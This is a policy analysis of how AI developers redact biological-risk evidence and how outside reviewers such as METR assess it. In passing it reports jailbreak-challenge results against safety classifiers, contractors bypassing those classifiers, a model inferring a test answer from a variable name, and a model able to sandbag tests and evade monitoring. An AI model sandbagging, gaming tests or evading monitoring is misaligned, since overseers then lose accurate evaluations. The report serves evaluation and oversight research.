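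The notice does not match the reasons to particular passages, but another appendix identifies two of the omissions. It lists what Anthropic's policy required at the time and the evidence for each requirement. One requirement was a compelling case that the company had mapped the ways an attacker could catastrophically misuse the model. The entry for it reads, "Details of our threat models are internal only." Another requirement covered models that run on a partner's systems, and Anthropic withheld its evidence for that one "for confidentiality reasons". Anthropic presumably withheld the threat models because they could help an attacker, and the partner arrangements for business reasons.

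The missing threat models are the larger gap in the biological argument. Anthropic trained its classifiers to block particular routes to a weapon and conceded that its protection was weaker against others. The public summary describes the attacker the company expects, who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, but does not identify the routes. This redaction is easy to defend, because publishing the routes would show an attacker which ones the classifiers cover and, by elimination, which they don't. But without them, biologists outside the company cannot judge whether Anthropic chose the right ones.

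Anthropic did publish how often its classifiers blocked test material. They blocked 64.6 percent of the items in WMDP and 72.3 percent in the Virology Capabilities Test, two question sets from outside researchers, and 100 percent in an internal biology test. Anthropic said it did not expect to block everything in the outside sets because they leave out the most dangerous questions. That explanation is fair, but the company has not published the internal test.

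The most detailed evidence from human attackers concerned chemistry. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic even published one of the questions, on mustard gas. It gave less detail about the classifiers it was about to release, writing only that testers had found "several" jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer answers than an unprotected model would give. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had published the number of jailbreaks or the hours each one took, and those figures would have been of almost no use to an attacker.

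### The February 2026 Risk Report and its missing appendix

Anthropic later settled on two reasons for redacting text. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which an AI model damages the work of the organization using it, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would "directly increase risks related to misuse". It also removed commercially sensitive information, but only where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic chose the redactions itself, but it showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In February 2026, Anthropic gave nearly the same two reasons in a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

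In the Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The two chapters on these weapons run from page 62 to page 85. The table of contents marks none of their sections as redacted, though it would not show a sentence or paragraph missing from within a section.

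The only section that the list marks is the missing appendix, 7.7. The next appendix begins on the same page, so readers cannot judge how long the original was. It may have covered security, since it sits beside the appendix on protecting model weights, but this is a guess, and the heading gives no better clue. Security would bear on biology indirectly, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers. The five redacted passages that METR read do not help, because they came from the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

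In the chapter on known weapons, the numbering in the list of protections skips from 4.5.2.7, on model weight security, to 4.5.2.9. This is most likely a numbering error, but since Anthropic does remove sections, readers can't rule out that it removed one here and forgot to mark it.

### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, lists four grounds for redacting a Risk Report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic commits to keeping redactions to a minimum, but the list is open-ended and omits the earlier test of public benefit. Only public safety is clearly about hazards. Legal compliance could involve hazards or business interests, because it includes both export controls and contracts with other companies. The policy's introduction gives two examples of sensitive details that the company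 expects to remove, its training methods and the organizations it works with, and neither is a biological hazard.

The third version of the policy also calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions tied fixed protections to fixed levels of ability. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong. Redaction hinders readers more under this approach, because the argument is most of what they have to check. Mowshowitz also points out that the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic narrowed the scope openly, since readers can see the change by comparing the documents.

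Employees see much more than the public does. At least 200 get the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted one. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, approve each report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Anthropic points out that employees with the full report could object if the public version left out something important. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But these employees work for the company they would be criticizing, and most of them probably know little virology. Anyone who did object publicly could describe the problem only in general terms, because the details would be in the redacted text.

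The policy does not list any government among the recipients. Its closest equivalent to a confidential annex is a plan for models that cross the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic would then identify the most worrying specific routes to a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and "share this content with policymakers". So far, Anthropic has judged that its models fall short of that threshold. The plan does not specify which policymakers would receive the material or how much of its evidence Anthropic would include.

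### Who can order an outside review

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. It gained this power in version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic may withhold information from the reviewers only where it must do so to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

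The reviewers must describe in general terms what the company redacted, and judge whether its public reasons are sound and whether it reasonably weighed them against the public's interest in transparency. They must also say whether any of their own disagreements with the report depend on redacted text. Readers would then know, for example, if a virologist had rejected the biological conclusion because of a redacted passage.

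Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions, and the report covers a "highly capable" model. The policy defines this as a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, regardless of its biological ability. If a model had crossed both weapons thresholds but not the research one, Anthropic could redact both weapons chapters, and the policy would not require an outsider to read them unless the Trust requested a review.

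The Trust would then be the main safeguard. It had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and Mowshowitz wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase that he would at least request one next time if he were the Trust. The findings of reviews it requests may also be kept private.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed about biology

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and rated biological risk as low but not negligible. The higher misalignment estimate was the main news in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

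For novel weapons, Anthropic published rough odds as well as a rating. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and, after a success, a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that the group uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if there are about ten such groups. He thinks several of the figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. These numbers would not help an attacker, and critics can use them to show which step they dispute, which they could not do with only a rating of "low".

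The contractor disclosure was more serious. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed its biological classifiers, until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so Anthropic could find the conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even an attacker seeking help with a known weapon, and that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them as a red-teamer.

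Readers of the May 2025 safeguards report had no way to know this. In the report, Anthropic said it gave unfiltered access to some users with a legitimate need after vetting them manually, and it committed to testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The contractor gap opened that same month and stayed open every day until the following April. It gave far fewer people access than a public jailbreak would, but the published account of who could use an unfiltered model left out tens of thousands of people.

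Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent through the platforms in that period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

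The check on the 62 is fairly reassuring. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence, because the transcripts of an attacker who had taken a job as a red-teamer would have been among the 378 it was drawn from. Finding nothing in the sample is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as about 35 bad transcripts in that group. Readers can calculate this only because Anthropic published the counts. The review also depends on how reliably the model flagged dangerous conversations.

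The full text of the February report would not have revealed the problem, because the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August Anthropic revised its February rating from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made it think other "similar issues unknown to us" were more likely. In February, a reviewer would have had a better chance of finding the gap by asking for a list of every way to reach the models than by asking for the redacted passages.

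The August report describes a second failure involving contractors. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons, and would worry more that they might have copied its abilities into another model.

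### The incident Anthropic removed entirely

By contrast, Anthropic removed its whole account of another incident from the August report. The gap is at section 2.23.1.2, in the part about monitoring how people inside the company use its models, which is in the chapter on misalignment, not the one on weapons. The only public information about the incident's importance comes from a review in the same report, which Anthropic had Claude write.

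The company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It opens by acknowledging that a Claude model is reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it calls the draft candid and largely faithful. It then makes three criticisms:

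- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in.
- The redacted incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

Anthropic called these criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to say more about the reassuring section and the data failures. The Next Web reports no similar concession about the incident, and the account of it stayed out of the report.

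Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the review, and 24 minutes is a short time to review a document of this size. But the model had access to internal records that the public has not seen, and it objected to the company's own decision. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the objection, because readers would otherwise have had little reason to think this gap mattered more than any other.

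Whether Anthropic could have published an abstracted version depends on why the incident was sensitive. If the problem was a customer's name or the details of an internal system, Anthropic could have removed those and kept the cause, the sequence of events and the consequences. If the sequence of events would have exposed a weakness that was still open, even a short account might have been dangerous. Only someone who has read the redacted passage can tell which was the case. Anthropic's account of the contractor platforms is an example of an abstracted version in biology, giving the cause, scale and duration of the failure without printing any of the flagged conversations.

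Mowshowitz's favourable verdict on the August report was partly conditional on the redacted material not changing the overall assessment much. No independent reader had confirmed this, because the Trust had not asked for an outside review.

### Biological results in the system cards

Anthropic's system cards for three models it released in summer and early autumn 2026 give their conclusions on biological risk in the opening summaries. CB-1 is the threshold for known weapons, and CB-2 is the threshold for novel weapons.

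| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Anthropic's qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic treats the model as having these capabilities | Not crossed | "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic treats the model as having these capabilities | Not crossed | Its risk does not exceed that of Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic judges that the model has these capabilities | Not crossed | "with some uncertainty" |

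The wording for CB-1 is firmer in the last of these cards, where Anthropic judges that the model has the ability. Its 2025 safeguards covered models on the weaker basis that it had failed to rule the danger out. The change makes little practical difference, since the stronger protections apply either way, but it makes the classifiers harder to dismiss as mere precaution.

The CB-2 verdicts are harder to check. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That sounds very close to the old threshold, which covered models that could "significantly help" such groups. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Mythos 5 was in use by 12 June, 17 days later, when a US government directive led to its suspension.

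Anthropic said it made the change because the new threshold tracks the danger of concern more closely. The rewrite loosened only part of the test. In February the company had in mind weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, while the current policy includes weapons with comparable effects. A model might therefore have met the old standard for the amount of help but not for the severity of the weapon. Mowshowitz, who thinks companies should honour thresholds even when they no longer like them, described Anthropic as moving the goalposts while also imposing draconian biological classifiers. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most policy changes, so readers can follow this dispute, but they would need the evidence on how much help Mythos 5 gave to settle it.

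The Opus 5 card relies on that judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing the models is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but if the company was wrong about Mythos 5, the mistake would carry over to Opus 5.

The cards offer fewer new automated tests for CB-2 than one might expect. As far as MCNAIR could tell, the newest one behind the Mythos 5.1 assessment was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in the Opus 4.8 card on 28 May. The assessment also included evaluations run by people. The four questions from the first section are harder to answer for a system card than for a Risk Report:

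1. **What has Anthropic withheld?** The cards give scores, comparisons with other models and the experts' conclusions. They cannot safely include the weapon designs that the experts judged, or the most dangerous parts of the conversations.
2. **Has it marked the gaps?** The policy promises to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report but makes no such promise for system cards. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic assesses the model under its legal compliance framework as well as its own policy, so the card may double as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The company would then have to note any redaction, but not a detail that it never put in the summary.
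3. **What reason does it give?** Where a card simply leaves something out, Anthropic does not have to give a reason. The reason is obvious for a weapon design. It is much less obvious for the number of experts or the hours they spent with the model.
4. **Who has the full text?** The promise of 200 employee readers applies to Risk Reports and does not extend to the evidence behind a system card. The EU's AI Office probably has the strongest claim of any outsider, because Anthropic signed the code that lets the office request a detailed description of the tests and their results.

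## Outside reviewers who were shown the withheld text

Anthropic has shown outside reviewers some of the unpublished evidence behind its Risk Reports and let them publish their opinions. METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research, which is not about biology. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. It also found that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in a staff survey. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has reviewed a Risk Report with access to the unpublished data behind it.

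### How a chosen review works

The developer picks a reviewer and gives it confidential material, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. The reviewer asks questions and writes an opinion that refers to the material only in general terms. The developer checks the draft for confidential information before the reviewer publishes it.

Readers who can't see the withheld text can learn from a reviewer's opinion whether the developer had good reason to withhold it and whether all the evidence, including the withheld part, supports the developer's conclusion. A company may be right to remove a laboratory step and still have a weak case that its model is safe. After a pilot review of an Anthropic sabotage report in October 2025, METR (2025) judged the redactions "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly.

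### What METR received in 2026

The section METR reviewed concerns the danger that AI could automate research and development and make it move faster than society can cope with. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the unpublished evidence behind its opinion. Anthropic supplied a confidential supplement with three main parts:

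- an internal review of the Risk Report
- some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its own research
- the questions from a staff survey, with details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers

METR also used material from its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, including the five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

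Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the automated research section. The public text gave only Anthropic's summary of the important evidence. METR's review gave an opinion on the argument but did not judge whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest of the evidence.

### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company based its case mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold.

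The most reassuring answer available on the confidential survey form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would have ticked the same box. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, saying it had followed up with the five and found that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have reported that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent,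 some only after a follow-up, and that one had not answered.

The survey may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to help rule the higher risk level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them.

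METR's broader objection to the argument was that ruling out full automation was not sufficient. A model that cannot replace researchers entirely might still write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the direction. That could speed up AI development enough to cause the dangers that Anthropic described.

### METR's verdict and the expected corrections

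METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because it had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR published two versions of its review. The first assessed the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The second took account of two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in response:

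1. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered the key question.
2. It would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that the survey had asked about. Without that word, the report slightly overstated the result, because staff had not been asked about larger improvements.

These corrections describe the survey more accurately but do not make it stronger evidence. METR's doubts about the number of participants, the answer options and the reasoning remained in the second version. It advised readers to rely on the first.

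METR did not review the two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that it lacked expertise in that area. It did question one assumption that affects them. Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences because it expects models to master AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, perhaps one comparing models with human experts in several fields.

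The survey's faults could also affect biological assessments, because Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons depend on expert opinion much as the automated research section depended on staff opinion. A virologist who saw only the redacted paragraphs might miss a badly worded scoring sheet, or an expert whose dissent disappeared in a follow-up conversation. A biological reviewer should therefore ask for the scoring sheets and individual answers, which could matter more than the redacted text.

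A reviewer of biological risk would also have less outside evidence to use. Most people use Claude with biological classifiers running, so months of uneventful public use show little about what the model could do without them. Anyone who got serious help with a weapon would also be unlikely to disclose it.

### SecureBio's access to the biological evidence

MCNAIR, the group that assessed the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card from public evidence, gives the fullest description of SecureBio's access. It cites SecureBio's report on "a recent Anthropic Risk Report" as an example of how an outsider can reach public conclusions about chemical and biological risk. MCNAIR says such a reviewer receives all the unpublished data behind the risk judgement and gets answers to follow-up questions.

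That would be more access than METR had, since it received only some of the monitoring results and summaries of the conversations with staff. It would also let a reviewer settle questions that readers of a system card can't. For example, MCNAIR suspected that one automated test of Mythos 5.1 had not drawn out the model's full ability, but could not be certain without more information. A reviewer with the unpublished data could look at the test records or ask Anthropic to explain.

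MCNAIR does not report SecureBio's verdict, any opinion on the redactions, which edition SecureBio reviewed, or the terms on which SecureBio could publish. MCNAIR's account is good evidence that specialists outside Anthropic can examine the biological case in full, but not that SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings or thought the redactions fair.

A review of one Risk Report also does not cover later models. MCNAIR found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1. The company had given outsiders a nearly final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. If CAISI tested the model's biological abilities, it has not published the results.

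### The developer's choice of reviewer

An obvious objection to these reviews is that the company under review chooses the reviewer. A reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and the company can avoid reviewers it expects to be harsh. Anthropic's policy now partly addresses this by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve reviewers. When METR's review began in March 2026, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust and its board about them.

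Anthropic's current policy also excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". It would still allow a reviewer that earned half its income from AI developers. Reviewers must have significant experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities, and the policy stresses knowledge of how such tests can mislead. It does not specifically require knowledge of biology, but Anthropic may divide a Risk Report among several reviewers by expertise, so it could send the weapons chapters to biologists.

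Few organizations know both virology and AI testing, and the ones that do, such as SecureBio, tend to have worked with the developers already. *SecureBio*, an entry in a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists the organization as co-developer of several biological tests that Anthropic used, including long virology tasks and a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counts SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the three public benchmarks that developers use most often in this area.

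Building tests for a company is different from owning a stake in it, so the policy's ban on financial interests may not apply. Reviewers who wrote a test are well placed to notice when a developer has run it badly or read too much into the score, but less able to judge whether it was the right test, since they would be criticizing their own work. It would be sensible to add a second reviewer for that question who had no part in designing the tests.

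### Access and the power to block publication

The developer also decides what the reviewer sees. METR could ask for more, but only about evidence it knew or suspected existed. It tried to mark every point where its conclusions drew on unpublished evidence, so readers can at least tell which parts they have to take on trust. METR also reported that Anthropic's public summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with what it had received.

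The terms of METR's pilot were weaker in several ways than the ones Anthropic has set for a full review:

| Term | METR's pilot | Anthropic's policy for a full review |
|---|---|---|
| Material supplied | A confidential supplement, answers to questions and evidence from an earlier review | The Risk Report, with text removed only to obey the law or protect legal rights |
| Opinion on what was withheld | Not given | Required |
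| Time allowed | About seven weeks from the start to the final drafts | 30 days, as a target |
| Changes to the reviewer's text | Anthropic could redact sensitive information | The reviewer may not disclose confidential information |
| Power to block publication | Yes | None stated |

Anthropic's power to veto publication of METR's review entirely is the most troubling, because a favorable review is less convincing when the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one. The veto is also hard to reconcile with the policy in force at the time, which already promised reviewers freedom to publish anything that was not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic had treated them. However, those terms applied to full reviews, and METR described its own as part of a pilot.

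The veto probably did little harm in this case. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, which found the company's evidence inadequate and reported an embarrassing mistake in its survey. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the company had blocked it. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact only sensitive details, and to let reviewers disclose that a developer has made redactions.

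METR obtained something close to this in a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents acting against the companies that use them. According to METR, the four companies could decide which unpublished evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers learn that the redactions do not hide the main reasons for the conclusions. A reviewer of biological risk could make the same statement without revealing anything about a pathogen.

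Outside reviews can also come too late. METR's review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the Risk Report nor the review covered. The policy does not require a reviewer to finish before Anthropic's board and the Trust consider a Risk Report, though the company hopes reviews will eventually be done by then. A late review can still correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't inform the decision to release the model.

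Despite these weaknesses, METR's review is a strong argument for the practice. Someone who read only the Risk Report would have seen a unanimous survey and could not have discovered the missing answer. Without such a review, usually no outsider examines the evidence on biology and publishes an opinion, at least in the United States. Readers learn more when a chosen reviewer is willing to disagree in public, as METR was.

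Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October that it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders typically get. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, but it would take a law like the Illinois audit requirement to entitle them to see material a developer preferred to withhold.

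## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind report biological tests

OpenAI publishes scores, human baselines and thresholds for most of its biological tests, so readers can check some of the reasoning behind its conclusions. It made an exception in November 2026, after two experts tried to get ideas for new biological threats from its GPT-6.2 Astra model. It published only their verdict, explaining that the findings could be dangerous. Google DeepMind's best-known dispute over safety reporting arose in 2025, when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card.

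### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets out the company's rules on dangerous abilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI reduced the levels of ability to two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. These levels roughly match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

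ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, was the first product to which OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced the decision in July 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, explains that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, so the High label does not always mean that OpenAI has proof of the ability.

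High has since become the usual rating for OpenAI's main models. The company applied it to all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. It has not rated any of them Critical in biology. Tests for High therefore have little effect on its decisions now, and tests for Critical matter more.

### The scores for GPT-6 Astra

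OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level. All four concern practical laboratory skill, which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for a novice.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, from SecureBio | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
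| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and the ordinary score does not distinguish a refusal from not knowing the answer. The last column therefore counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit on what the model knows. On the tacit knowledge test, this adjustment moves the result from below the threshold to above it.

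OpenAI published both scores and the number of questions, so a reader can check whether the adjustment is reasonable. The figures correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is still above the threshold.

The virology result also agrees with an outside measurement. Without the same refusals, OpenAI's figures imply a score of about 60 percent. SecureBio's tests put GPT-6 Astra at about 58 percent, judging by the comparison in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). This agreement is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it does not show that the questions measure the right skill, because SecureBio wrote them.

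GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold only on ProtocolQA, in which the model must find the mistake in a common laboratory procedure. With 108 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around its adjusted score is about 36 to 55 percent, which just includes the threshold of 54 percent. The human baselines are also uncertain, because OpenAI sets the threshold on this test and on TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which depends on a few individuals when there are only 12 or 19 experts.

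OpenAI gives less detail about elicitation for these four tests. It says it tried various prompts and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) "where relevant", and warns that further effort might bring out more ability. A score of 41.36 percent on 108 questions does not correspond to a whole number of right answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit, but it does not specify which in its description of the test.

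### Proxy tests for the Critical level

In the four tests for Critical, a model must predict the results of real experiments. None of the tests involves designing a pathogen, but OpenAI treats success on them as a sign of skills that could help someone design one.

| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Best score for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
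| SHP2 protein function | How single mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells with receptors from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The best scores on the last two tests come from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which OpenAI trains without the usual refusals. OpenAI describes its elicitation in detail for some of these tests. On the AAV test, for example, the model received 5,000 labelled sequences, a Python environment and web search before predicting results for 1,100 more sequences.

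The thresholds are less well supported than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says of three that setting a threshold "is difficult". It based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, but gives the resulting numbers without showing how much the experts disagreed. If several experts had set the SHP2 threshold at 0.40, the model would have reached the level they considered dangerous. OpenAI could publish the range of their answers without helping an attacker.

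OpenAI also published the flaws in a test it was retiring. The model had to identify which of five proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one does. GPT-6 Astra scored zero, compared with 7.6 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 30 percent. Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had worked out that there was only one from a variable name containing "single_true". If the report had said only "below threshold", readers would have trusted a faulty test.

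### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the tests for a High rating and rose slightly overall on the tests for a Critical rating. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating for biology but is not confident that they don't.

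His main worry is that the models may recognize tests and hold back, which is called sandbagging. This concern gained some support in September, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when instructed to evade monitoring. Because the model was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it sandbagged on the biology tests. But a low score from a model with that ability is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older model, however precisely the company reports it.

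The GPT-6.2 card includes several new biological tests, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes at length:

- **Bio-Probe** tests whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public.
- **EUREKA-Bench** asks the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, then grades their accuracy and their novelty separately.
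- **A laboratory automation test by Sequitur Research** measures how much of a simulated experiment the model can carry out alone. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes, in work that would take weeks in a real laboratory.

OpenAI describes all three as exploratory. It has not yet decided what result on the laboratory test would be worrying, so readers could not tell even from a precise score whether the model had passed. The test is still relevant to the part of the Critical definition about completing the work without human intervention, which the four prediction tests hardly address.

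### One result in numbers and one in words

Two leading specialists in pandemic science looked for new threats in GPT-6.2 Astra. They used a "railfree" version of the model, without its biological safeguards, and tried to get it to reveal sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. OpenAI explains that publishing specific findings "could itself pose a safety risk" by drawing attention to harmful ideas. The Frontier Model Forum described this attention hazard in 2025. It is a stronger reason for secrecy here than in most tests, because the results would be the dangerous ideas themselves.

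Turner quotes the published conclusion from the experts' internal report that the model "shows weakness" in open-ended thinking about biological threats and "struggles" to combine known concepts into new ones.

The virology test reported in September is a useful comparison. OpenAI published none of the test's 322 questions in the card, but readers know who wrote them, that a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, and that human experts averaged 22.1 percent under that rule. Readers can calculate from the numbers that the margin of error is about five points either way and that the model is far above the threshold. They can also compare the score with SecureBio's or with the next model's.

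Readers can't do any of this with the verdict on new threats. They don't know how many hours the experts spent or how many prompts they tried before judging that the model had failed. They also don't know what the experts compared the model with. A model could be weak by the standards of a leading pandemic scientist and still have better ideas than most people who would want to misuse it. Finally, readers don't know whether the experts agreed completely or one was more worried than the other.

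The experts looked for sensitive information about both existing and new threats, but the published verdict covers only the model's ability to come up with new ones. Readers cannot tell whether the model revealed anything non-public about known pathogens.

The experts also kept their prompts minimal and open-ended, to imitate someone without specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. But the Critical threshold is partly about helping experts, who would ask better questions. Even the full internal report might therefore not show what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

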